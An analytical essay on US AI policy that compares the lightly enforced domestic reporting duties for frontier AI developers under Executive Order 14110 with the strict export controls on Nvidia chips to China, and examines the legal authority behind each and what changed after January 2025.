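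The threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ operations a second, applied to machines in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits a second. The order did not say whether to count 8-bit or 16-bit operations. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so for 100,000 of them:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ = 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

That is just under the threshold. If the owner counted 8-bit operations, the same building would reach about 2 × 10²⁰, twice the threshold. The score BIS uses in its chip controls corrects for this difference, but the domestic rules do not.

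BIS revised other details in its proposed permanent rule, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It told companies not to count the higher speeds that manufacturers often advertise but that chips reach only by skipping multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity. It raised the link-speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second. It also dropped the condition that the machines share one data centre, so an owner could not have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two buildings with a fast enough connection. It left the biological models for a separate survey.

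BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It wrote that the threshold for models "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". In 2024 the duties therefore fell mainly on companies that were planning a larger model than any on the market or that owned a very large cluster.

The range of zero to 15 is strange because BIS had already required companies to answer a survey on these subjects. BIS may have been protecting confidential answers, or it may still have been unsure after the survey. It cited public research by Epoch AI, rather than its own data, for its statement about existing models.

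### A survey and an unfinished rule

BIS sent out that survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. The agency regularly surveys industries that supply the armed forces, and according to its guidance, the Defense Production Act requires the companies it identifies to respond. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that the government had used the act "to compel" reports from the developers of the most powerful systems. It also mentioned a draft rule under which cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained such models.

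Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey most broadly. She said companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety data "so we can review it", according to a tracker of the order kept by Stanford HAI, the university's AI policy and research institute. Her first claim overstated the duty, because developers train new language models all the time and few of those models would have come near the threshold. Officials could review the data, as she said, but could not reject a model because of it.

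In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace what it now called a "pilot survey" with regular reporting, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced. The rule would have applied to companies, universities and even individuals in the United States, and to the foreign branches of American companies. It would have worked like this:

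1. Every 15 January, April, July and October, a company emails BIS if it plans to train a model or acquire a cluster above the thresholds within the next six months.
2. BIS sends back a list of questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them. If BIS wants something clarified, the company has seven days, and can ask for more.
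4. A company with no further plans of this kind confirms that each quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row it can stop writing until it has something new to report.

The company would never have had to wait for BIS. It could have emailed BIS on the morning of 15 April and started training that afternoon, and it could have released the finished model while BIS was still reading its answers. If it had planned and completed a training run between two reporting dates, BIS would have learned of it only afterwards. That was unlikely with such large models, because developers have to arrange chips and electricity long in advance.

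The Federal Register notice estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together. If 15 companies shared it equally, each would have spent about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time. With only five companies, each would have spent 1,000 hours, about half a working year. Either is a small burden for a company that can afford to train a model above the threshold. Official estimates of paperwork can be too low, but even ten times as many hours would be a fairly small burden for such a company.

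In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that the proposed rule would require little more of developers than "an e-mail or two" every few months, but that it might be the most important AI regulation the federal government had yet proposed. Companies decided what to share and when under the voluntary commitments, whereas BIS would have decided under the rule, and companies that refused could have faced civil and criminal penalties. BIS could also have asked about topics beyond those the rule listed. Over time, officials would have learned what to ask and how to interpret the answers, which any stricter system would require.

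Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon, unless the next administration dropped it. BIS stopped taking comments on 11 October 2024, a little over three months before Biden left office, and never finalized the rule. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the Commerce Department's regulations. On 20 July 2026, part 702 still ended at section 702.6 in eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated edition of those regulations.

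Official statements do not settle whether companies had to keep reporting after they answered the January survey. The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", and Raimondo's remark suggests that the duty continued. But the survey is the only collection that the government is known to have carried out, and Bullock describes it as "one-off". If Bullock is right, a developer that began planning a very large model in November 2024 had no regular procedure for making the reports the order called for, and the reporting duty was weaker at the end of Biden's term than the order's wording implies.

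### What became of the answers

Commerce has never said which companies had to answer the survey. The Stanford HAI researchers marked an item in the order as done only if they could find independent evidence, and at the end of May 2024 they still listed this one as "in progress". They noted that full implementation would require continually collecting and evaluating information, and that companies, lobbyists and members of Congress were pushing back.

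The fullest official account of what companies reported is one sentence in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The department wrote that companies had told it about the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters, which were all the main subjects it had asked about. It did not say how many companies had reported or describe anything it had learned.

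Confidentiality partly explains this silence. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. But Commerce could still have said that the scheme had been useful. The department's *National Security Fact Sheet*, published in December 2024, lists achievements including the chip controls, the 584 Chinese organisations that BIS had added to the Entity List under Biden, and the AI Safety Institute's tests of new models. It omits the AI reports, although the companies' test results were just as relevant to national security as the institute's. This omission is weak evidence that the reports were not central to the department's work.

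There is no public sign that the government ever acted on a report, for instance by asking a developer to strengthen its security or postpone a release, though officials might have done so privately. They had not described such action as the purpose of the reports. The proposed rule justified the reports mainly by the needs of the defence industry, which would have to build advanced models into aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software to remain competitive. BIS wanted to know how many companies were developing such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether the government should step in to "stimulate development". Even when it discussed dangerous abilities, it spoke of investing in the defence industry to counteract them and of making sure there were adequate safeguards against theft and misuse.

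The law firm Winston & Strawn advised clients in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* that the reports would also give the government early notice of activities it might want to restrict from export to China. A worrying report from an American developer could then have led to a new export control, while the developer remained free to sell the same model at home.

### The case that domestic policy was heavy

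Critics who considered Biden's domestic policy heavy could cite much more than section 4.2. Executive Order 14110 ran to over a hundred pages and touched on hiring, housing, health care, privacy, competition and workers' rights. But many of its instructions concerned the government itself. When the first deadlines arrived, Tech Policy Press' *January 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024) noted that the early requirements had focused on federal agencies' use of AI, recruiting specialists and funding research.

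The measures differ a good deal in how close they came to the training of the most advanced models.

| Measure | Who had to comply | Did it touch frontier training? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4.2 reports | Developers and cluster owners above the thresholds | Yes, by requiring information about it |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Federal agencies | Only through what the agencies chose to buy |
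| Consumer protection law | Companies that deal with the public | Rarely; it mostly concerns products and what companies claim about them |
| Civil rights law | Employers, lenders, landlords and others who make decisions about people | Rarely; it mostly concerns how someone uses a model |
| Privacy and copyright law | Anyone who handles personal data or protected works | Sometimes, through the data used in training |
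| Guidelines for critical infrastructure | Operators of power grids and similar systems, if agencies made the guidelines mandatory | No |

The rules for agencies were the most detailed. DLA Piper told its clients that agencies had to monitor, assess and reduce the risks their AI systems posed to privacy, safety and equal treatment. Developers that wanted government contracts therefore had a reason to build products that could pass these checks. Other developers could ignore the rules and sell only to other customers, and the rules did not limit the size of the models that any developer trained.

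Existing law was stricter than any of the voluntary commitments, because a court could make a company pay for breaking the law. In the order, the administration promised to enforce consumer protection law against AI companies and stated that new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations". If a bank used a model that unlawfully turned away black applicants, the bank could be liable, as it would have been for a discriminatory paper form. Consumer law could also give a voluntary promise some legal weight, since a company that advertised safety tests it had never run would risk a case for deceiving its customers.

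These laws constrained AI companies, so the American AI industry under Biden was not unregulated. But they applied to small models as much as to large ones, and most had been in force for decades. They generally apply after someone has been harmed. Privacy and copyright law came closest to regulating training, since a court could find that a developer had no right to the data it used. Neither covers whether the finished model can help someone build a weapon, which was the danger that section 4.2 addressed.

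The loudest objections to section 4.2 came from outside the companies it covered. Several prominent Republican politicians attacked the use of the Defense Production Act, as did the Mercatus Center and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group. They mainly objected that the president was using emergency powers in peacetime, so their concern was more with his authority to impose the requirements than with the burden of complying.

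The developers' comments were milder. Anthropic asked BIS to collect reports twice a year instead of quarterly, allow more time for answers, adjust some definitions and store the information securely. OpenAI wanted BIS to request only standardised information relevant to national security and to use it for a limited purpose. According to Bullock, no leading developer that commented objected to compulsory reporting itself.

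In their comments, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly requested changes to timing, scope and paperwork. A developer that expected the rule to delay its models or change how it built them could easily have said so. But the comments don't prove that the burden was trivial, because the companies had reasons to stay on good terms with the administration and had already promised to share similar information, which would have made it awkward to oppose the rule.

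The estimate of 5,000 hours leaves out the risk that developers' answers could be leaked or stolen. A full set of answers would have shown what each leading American developer planned to train over the next six months, where its largest clusters were, how it guarded its model weights and which dangerous abilities its own testers had found. This information would have been very valuable to a rival company or a foreign intelligence service. BIS acknowledged that it was "extremely sensitive", and the notice proposing to collect it every quarter asked the public for advice on how to store it securely.

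## The same chips in Shanghai and in Virginia: a comparison in numbers

In late 2024, a supplier needed a US licence to send even one Nvidia H100 to a company in Shanghai. A company in Virginia could buy tens of thousands without a licence, and had to tell the government only if its cluster or its model passed a very high threshold.

### One chip

Nvidia's product page gives the H100's top speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, and an early datasheet from Nvidia (2024) notes that the speeds are half as high without it. The usable figure is therefore 1,979 trillion. Multiplying it by the bit length gives the chip's score under the export rules:

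1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100's performance was 3.3 times the limit of 4,800. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts it at almost ten times the limit, which is consistent with using the lower limit of 1,600 for dense chips such as the H100.

Even a single H100 needed a licence, whether it was shipped on its own or inside a server. One company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to exempt computers with only one controlled chip. The bureau refused, because sellers could then have avoided the rule by building chips into larger products.

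### A cluster in Virginia

An American owner had to report a cluster only if its theoretical maximum reached 10²⁰ operations a second. Counting 8-bit operations, that takes:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 chips

Counting 16-bit operations, it takes twice as many:

10²⁰ ÷ (9.895 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips

Either count is possible, because *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined an operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, without giving a bit length. The order measured a cluster's capacity "for training AI". Most developers then trained at 16-bit precision, which may favour the 16-bit figure, but Nvidia also advertises the H100's 8-bit mode for training. The order did not exclude sparsity either, so an official could have included it and put the threshold at about 25,300 chips.

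Officials had already met this problem in the chip controls. A company had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of "operations", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed and rewrote its measure to remove the ambiguity. BIS announced the new version on 17 October 2023, 13 days before Biden signed the order with its unadjusted count. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, but it still gave no bit length.

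### A training run

The reporting threshold for models requires one assumption. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top 16-bit speed. Then:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer that wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips. It would need about 38,600 if each chip performed 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and about 23,100 at 5 × 10¹⁴. A cluster of 29,000 H100s has a theoretical maximum of about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ 8-bit operations a second, so this developer would have had to report its model but not its cluster.

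A developer with 16,000 H100s would have owed neither. Its cluster's maximum was:

16,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

That is about a third of the threshold, and even with sparsity it would be under two thirds. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the cluster could put this much into a model:

16,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations

The developer could have trained one model continuously for 180 days before crossing the threshold. In a similar real case, Meta reported training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, on about 16,000 H100s using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

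There are two exceptions. If the developer had trained mainly on biological sequence data, the same cluster would have reached the lower threshold of 10²³ in just over four hours. A developer planning a later model above 10²⁶ also had to report that plan, whatever it was training at the time.

The Shanghai company could also have rented the cluster in Virginia. The order's provisional test for reports on foreign cloud customers was narrower than the one for American developers. It applied only if the model took more than 10²⁶ operations *and* the cluster could perform 10²⁰ a second. A Chinese customer who rented 29,000 H100s for a little over 100 days would have fallen outside it, while an American developer doing the same on its own chips would have had to report. Commerce could have changed the test, and in late 2024 it still had only a draft rule.

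### Permission, penalties and budgets

A seller with an order from Shanghai had to wait for officials to decide, while in Virginia the company decided for itself.

The penalties differed almost as much. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, part of the Export Control Reform Act, sets a fine of up to $1 million for a wilful violation of the export rules and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A convicted exporter can also lose the goods and the proceeds, and BIS can bar it from exporting for up to ten years.

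BIS can also impose civil fines after a hearing, and these may matter more for a large company. The maximum for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The government raises the fixed amount every year for inflation, and a Stony Brook University compliance guide listed it as $308,901 for 2021 and 2022. The fixed amount would apply to a single H100. The maximum for the order of about 2,000 smuggled chips that sold for $103 million would be $206 million.

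Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code as *§ 4555. Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, applies to the domestic reports. A person who wilfully fails to provide required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the fine in 1992, from $1,000. Both sets of maximums were still in the official text of April 2026.

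A company that ignored the survey would probably not have gone straight to a criminal trial. Under *15 C.F.R. § 702.5*, BIS can first issue a subpoena, and if the company refuses to comply, the government can ask a federal court to order an answer. Defying that order could cost the company far more than $10,000, because judges can punish contempt. A company that lied in its answers could also be charged with making false statements to the government, which carries up to five years in prison. The ratios of 100 to one for fines and 20 to one for prison therefore exaggerate the difference somewhat, but the domestic side has nothing like a civil fine of twice the value of the deal.

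| | H100s for Shanghai | H100s in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest quantity covered | One chip | A cluster of about 50,500 or 101,000, depending on precision |
| Who decides | BIS, with Defense, State and Energy | The company |
| Must the company wait? | Yes, and officials presume refusal | No |
| Longest prison term for a wilful breach | 20 years | One year |
| Largest criminal fine | $1 million | $10,000 |
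| Largest civil fine | About $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction's value | None in section 705; a court can order an answer |

The budgets show a similar gap, though they are harder to compare. BIS had about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year. Congress's spending agreement for that year allowed NIST up to $10 million to set up the AI Safety Institute, roughly a nineteenth as much. But BIS's budget had to cover all dual-use exports and the AI survey, while the institute did not process licences or prosecute violations. A larger budget would not have given the institute the power to stop a model's release.

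### The same weights in Virginia and abroad

The comparison is closer for model weights, because the Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights and the domestic reporting requirement both used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

If the developer with 29,000 H100s extends its training run slightly past 100 days, it crosses the threshold. If it then stores the weights on a server in Virginia, it needs no licence to keep them, copy them to another of its data centres in the United States or sell Americans access to the model. It must report to the government who holds the weights and how it guards them.

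A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up two terabytes, so a link of ten gigabits a second could carry a copy abroad in under half an hour. The Diffusion Rule's requirements at the receiving end depended on both who would hold the copy and where.

| Where the copy goes | What the Diffusion Rule required |
|---|---|
| The American developer's own data centre in Brazil | No individual licence, if the site met the security conditions |
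| A Brazilian company's data centre in Brazil | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| A Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| A public website, for anyone to download | No licence |

Few developers would have used the route in the last row, because publishing the weights gives away a product that was expensive to make. BIS could therefore rely on developers' commercial self-interest to keep most of the best weights private, and the rule dealt mainly with private transfers and theft.

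*2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) called the new restrictions "completely unprecedented in scope and scale". That is a fair description of the chip controls. The controls on model weights were new in form, but no existing model was large enough to be covered. Trump revoked the order before exporters had to comply with the rule's restrictions, so no company had to comply with both at once.

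### Coverage, burden and benefit

The comparison for chips can be expressed as a single ratio. A score of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the threshold for reporting a cluster was about 167,000 times as high. Counting 16-bit operations instead, and using the limit of 1,600 for dense chips, raises the ratio to a million. Both figures come from the same rules, so anyone who quotes one should explain how they counted.

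In any version, the ratio measures how small a quantity brings someone under the rules, so it is a poor guide to what a buyer could obtain. China could import Nvidia's H20 without a licence. The chip performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so about 338,000 of them match the cluster threshold in Virginia, and China imported roughly 1.5 million. In principle, a Chinese company could have built a cluster big enough to need reporting in Virginia without its supplier applying for a single licence. One obstacle was a separate control on goods for Chinese "supercomputers", which the Bureau of Industry and Security could have applied to a cluster of that size even if each chip was below the limits.

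The ratio doesn't measure burden either. The main burden of the licence requirement was lost sales, whereas a developer that spent several hundred hours on its reports still had its chips and its model. On paperwork alone, the reports look like the heavier duty. In its January 2026 rule on the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that a standard licence application takes 29.7 minutes. Its estimate for the domestic reports was 5,000 hours a year across all companies, enough for about 10,000 such applications. Exporters would probably dispute the half-hour figure, since a serious application takes lawyers and engineers much longer.

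If Biden had set the reporting threshold at one H100, the ratio would have almost disappeared and thousands of universities and small companies would have had to file reports, but none of them would have needed permission to train anything.

The policies' benefits are even harder to judge from these numbers. An H100 refused to a buyer counts the same whether that buyer is a Shanghai hospital or a weapons laboratory, and a report counts the same whether it alerts officials to a dangerous model or goes unread.

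## Whether law or choice kept the domestic rules light

Biden required licences for exporting the best chips to China but not for training a model at home. Either he had no legal power to require a licence for training, or he did not want to. Interpretations of his policy differ most on this question. The difference in strictness is weak evidence of his priorities if he lacked the power, but if he had it and chose not to use it, it is more plausible that he followed a single strategy of denying chips to China while sparing American companies.

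### The law behind each set of rules

The chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the executive branch decide which goods, software and technology need an export licence. Congress largely exempted those decisions from *notice and comment*, the procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers the public's replies before adopting it. BIS often invites comments anyway, but by then the rule may already be in force.

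Commerce can act even faster by sending an is-informed letter, which, according to Just Security, can cover any activity that it finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from July 2024, quotes Commerce Secretary Raimondo on what she would do if chip companies redesigned a product to get around a limit: "I'm going to control it the very next day."

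She had no such power over training at home. The institute searched existing statutes, including some long shots, for anything that could support a full licensing system for creating and releasing advanced models. Its short answer was "no", and it thought such a system "would almost certainly require new legislation". Congress was still at the drafting stage two years later. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes a 269-page discussion draft of a federal AI law that a Republican and a Democrat in the House released in June 2026.

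The Biden administration relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act to require its reports. The section, which BIS quoted in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register in September 2024, lets the president "obtain such information from" any person, and "require such reports", as "may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. He may also inspect records and premises, take sworn testimony and study whether American industry can support the national defence. These are wide powers to gather information, but section 705 does not mention approving, delaying or forbidding anything, so a government lawyer could use it to justify a quarterly questionnaire but hardly a licence.

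The power was also temporary. Congress had last renewed the act in 2019, for six years, so even a finished reporting rule would have depended on Congress renewing the act again by September 2025.

### The fight over the Defense Production Act

Some critics thought even the questionnaire was unlawful. The fullest version of this argument comes from Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center brief. Mehra concedes that the language of section 705 is broad. Her case depends on the purpose for which the president may use it:

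1. The president may collect information only to enforce or administer the act.
2. The act exists to secure supplies for "national defense", which Congress defined through a list that includes military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.
3. Presidents have mostly used it against real shortages, for example of minerals in the 1950s and ventilators in 2020.
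4. Advanced AI is not in short supply, and Biden's order dealt largely with harms that might happen later.
5. The reporting duty therefore lacks a close enough link, or "nexus", to the purpose of the act. A federal appeals court required such a link when it reviewed an order by President Clinton on government purchasing.

Mehra applies this standard to both parties. She also objects to Trump's use of the act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and to Biden's use of it to speed up baby formula production.

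BIS had made its case four months earlier, in the proposed rule. It cited the act's clause on industry studies and the act's statement that the international competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support the national defence. BIS argued that the defence industry would need advanced models, so a survey of AI developers was a survey of defence suppliers, and even the developers' safety tests were relevant.

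BIS has the stronger argument. Mehra quotes passages from Biden's order about labelling AI-made content, discrimination and displaced workers as if they were the reasons for the reporting duty. Those passages come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, while section 4.2, which creates the duty, refers to the national defence and critical infrastructure. She also thinks courts would probably defer to Trump if he required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, which is close to what Biden's order asked for.

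The government had a harder time justifying how long the duty would last. Past surveys covered an industry at a single point in time, and BIS had last studied American AI companies in 1994, but Biden's order called for reports "on an ongoing basis". The Institute for Law & AI considers the main public objections "legally dubious" but finds the ongoing requirement unusual. It notes that when Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on people in business. Nobody had challenged the reporting duty in court by July 2024, and Trump revoked the order six months later, so courts may never rule on the dispute.

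BIS had justified the reports as a study of the defence industry, so it would have struggled to use the same section to limit what companies built. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, examined the act again when the Trump administration was considering a review system for new models. They concluded that even forcing a company to hand over a model for vetting "does not fit neatly" into any of the act's powers.

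### How courts would have treated a licence

If Biden had tried to require a licence for training under an old statute, he would have run into the *major questions doctrine*. Courts applying it hesitate to find that Congress gave an agency a power of great economic or political significance unless Congress said so clearly. Mehra suggests that even the reporting duty might be significant enough to trigger the doctrine, because of what compliance could cost. That is hard to believe, since BIS expected the duty to involve so little paperwork. A licence is much more likely to trigger it, since an official could use one to stop a company from developing its main product. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the doctrine would require Congress to pass a new law before any agency could start approving or refusing models.

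The chip controls are safer from this challenge because the 2018 act explicitly grants a licensing power. Mehra adds that courts defer more to presidents in foreign affairs, where the Constitution gives them powers of their own. In 2018, for instance, the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on entry from certain countries without raising the doctrine. Biden therefore took less legal risk with an ambitious rule aimed abroad than with one aimed at home.

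Free speech law also treats chips and models differently. Nobody seriously argues that selling a chip is a form of expression, but software is a harder case. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, argued that export licensing restricted his speech before he could publish, and a federal court agreed. The Supreme Court never took up the case, and the ruling does not bind other courts.

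Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, more readily than model weights, which are instructions to a machine that no person can read. Even if a court decided that releasing a model was speech, they think a licensing scheme could survive if it had four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- prompt decisions;
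- a right to go to court;
- a duty on the government to justify each refusal.

A rule aimed at particular content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, might face the toughest test, *strict scrutiny*. The government would have to show that it had a compelling interest and had drawn the rule narrowly. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution without requiring proof of an imminent attack, so the government can have a compelling interest in preventing harm that has not yet occurred.

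Mark and Scher favour this kind of regulation, which may make them optimistic. But the Institute for Law & AI also thinks restrictions on model weights are easier to defend than restrictions on other software. Biden lacked a licensing statute, but the Constitution would probably have affected how Congress wrote one more than whether it could.

### Powers that Biden left unused

He did have ways to impose something short of a general licence. The institute's memo describes several, most of which would have been new and legally risky.

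| Power | How it could have limited developers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation under the Defense Production Act | Officials allot scarce chips only to developers that meet safety conditions | No president had used allocation since the end of the Cold War |
| Industry agreements under the same act | Developers agree to limit the growth of training runs, with protection from antitrust suits | Every developer must be willing |
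| Emergency powers over foreign commerce | Developers must pass a safety evaluation before selling access abroad | They need a foreign party, and "informational materials" are exempt |
| Conditions in federal contracts | Contractors may not release an advanced model until someone has reviewed it | A company can turn down federal money |
| Consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission sues over a careless release and settles for audits or deletion of the model | It works case by case and suits weapons risks badly |

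The allocation power in the Defense Production Act was the closest to a domestic licence, and BIS already ran the system for using it. But the institute called this "an unprecedentedly aggressive use" of the act. Even during the pandemic, Biden's officials used the act to speed up production of vaccines and other supplies and never invoked allocation, so it would be unfair to call them lenient for not trying it on AI.

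Contract conditions are a better test of what Biden wanted. Courts review them leniently, and the institute thought they would probably uphold an order requiring safety terms in all federal AI contracts. Officials could also have barred contractors from doing business with companies that ignored the terms, which the institute considered novel but probably lawful. Biden used this kind of condition for a related risk when he required laboratories with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. He imposed nothing comparable on the release of AI models, a choice that is hard to attribute to legal limits.

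Export law was another possible way to stop a domestic release, though it was uncertain whether it covered models offered over the internet, whose weights stay on the company's own servers. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, which is why the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them. In June 2026 Commerce nevertheless required a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them from Americans as well. Biden may therefore have had the power to stop a domestic release through export law, though he never tried to use it.

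A president can also simply ask companies to limit a model's release. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) cites reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations. Biden's officials asked companies for promises and tests, but there is no public sign that they ever asked one to hold a model back.

### What officials said they wanted

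The White House does not appear to have asked Congress for the power to license AI training, or to have opposed giving anyone that power. A request might well have failed. Mehra counts more than 120 AI bills in Congress, of which only a handful became law, mostly as parts of larger acts that promoted research. But presidents often ask for laws they do not expect to get, if only to show what they want, so the lack of a request is some evidence that licensing was not among Biden's aims.

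Biden's officials did not talk as if the law had held them back. In November 2023, in remarks published by the Commerce Department, Raimondo presented "voluntary measures coupled with reporting requirements" as an important step towards safe AI development.

A year later, Raimondo seemed to go further. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, a speech to an international network of AI safety institutes, she said, "If we can’t certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn’t be released." Taken literally, that is the principle behind a licence, but she did not propose that anyone enforce it. In the same speech she said that the American AI Safety Institute "is not a regulator", praised its voluntary testing with OpenAI and Anthropic, and argued that its work helped to avoid "overly burdensome regulation".

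Buchanan later described the policy as unfinished. In March 2025 he told the journalist Ezra Klein, in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office, and that the next team would have to deal with it. This fits Bruce Reed's description of the 2023 promises as a bridge, but it is also a convenient claim to make after losing an election. Buchanan may be right about the intention, but such a foundation could have led to many kinds of policy, and he did not say that it was meant to lead to licensing.

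### Whether the duties were hardening

The order of October 2023 contains the best early evidence that Biden's officials meant to go further. They had 180 days to add AI safety guidance to the guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, and then 240 days to "develop and take steps" towards making suitable parts compulsory. If they finished the guidelines on time, in late April 2024, those steps were due by 23 December, four weeks before Biden left office. But any binding rules would have applied to companies that run power grids or water systems, so a developer could still have trained and released any model without breaking them.

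Another instruction, which concerned developers more directly, gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to report to the president on models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The report was to include recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of such models, and the order mentioned compulsory safety evaluations as one possibility. Biden was clearly willing to consider limits on training, but he did not commit to any. His memorandum of October 2024, a year after the order, still relied on developers' cooperation for testing before release.

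BIS also proposed to replace a single survey with quarterly notices. Companies would have had to report more regularly, but the change would not have limited what they could do. BIS expected more companies to cross the reporting thresholds as AI advanced, but said it would update the thresholds over time, which "may limit the number" of new companies covered.

BIS was also slow to write the reporting rule. It took more than ten months to propose the rule and had not finished it when Biden left office, nearly fifteen months after he signed the order. The law explains some of the difference from the chip controls, because BIS could put export rules into force without waiting for comments. But it does not explain why BIS failed to finish the reporting rule in the 14 weeks it had left after the comment period closed, when none of the leading developers that had commented objected to compulsory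 reporting itself. Officials may have thought the work pointless after Trump won, because he had promised to repeal the underlying order. Yet BIS completed the AI Diffusion Rule, a far longer and more controversial measure that Trump would also inherit, so it evidently cared more about finishing the export rule.

Biden issued the most demanding domestic measure on 14 January 2025, the day after BIS announced the Diffusion Rule. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), offered federal land to companies that wanted to build data centres for the most advanced AI. The Defense and Energy departments were each to find at least three sites, if possible, and to choose the winning bids by 30 June. The data centres were meant to be running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

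In return, the two departments were to write conditions into the leases. A company that owned or operated such a data centre would have to:

- follow government-chosen standards for physical and computer security, including the protection of model weights;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to help it evaluate models developed, run or stored at the site;
- report who had invested in the site and in the models running there, and exclude anyone the departments rejected on national security grounds;
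- cooperate in repeated assessments of what its models meant for national security.

This was the closest Biden's policy came to compulsory testing of the most advanced models. Under the 2024 arrangements, a company could decline to work with the institute, but one that signed a lease could not. The order also shows that Biden's lawyers had found a way to attach safety conditions to something developers wanted, much as the Institute for Law & AI had suggested for contracts, and they could have tried it a year earlier.

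Even so, the order did not make a model's release depend on its evaluation results. The agreement with the institute was for "collaborative research and evaluations", and the listed conditions did not include a minimum score. Officials might have added one when they wrote the leases, but the first deadline, for identifying sites, fell on 28 February, after Biden had left office. Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 in his *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. Even if the order had survived, a developer could have avoided these conditions by training the same model with the same chips on private land.

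## What changed and what stayed after January 2025

Since 20 January 2025, the Trump administration has changed the rules for chip buyers abroad and AI developers at home about a dozen times. A change widens the stringency gap if it moves chip buyers up the ladder of strictness or American developers down it, and narrows it if it does the opposite. Some of the biggest changes took place within the licence rung, so counting moves between rungs misses them.

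### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, so for a few months its chip policy was stricter than Biden's. When it allowed sales again that summer, it required licences and took 15% of the proceeds, so the H20 was formally under tighter control than when Biden left office.

Policy on the H200, by contrast, loosened. The chip far exceeds Biden's limits, so BIS would have refused a licence by default. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications case by case, and the government takes a 25% fee. Applicants must meet what a BIS spokesperson quoted by ABC News called "significant additional national security-related requirements", but those who do now have a realistic chance of approval.

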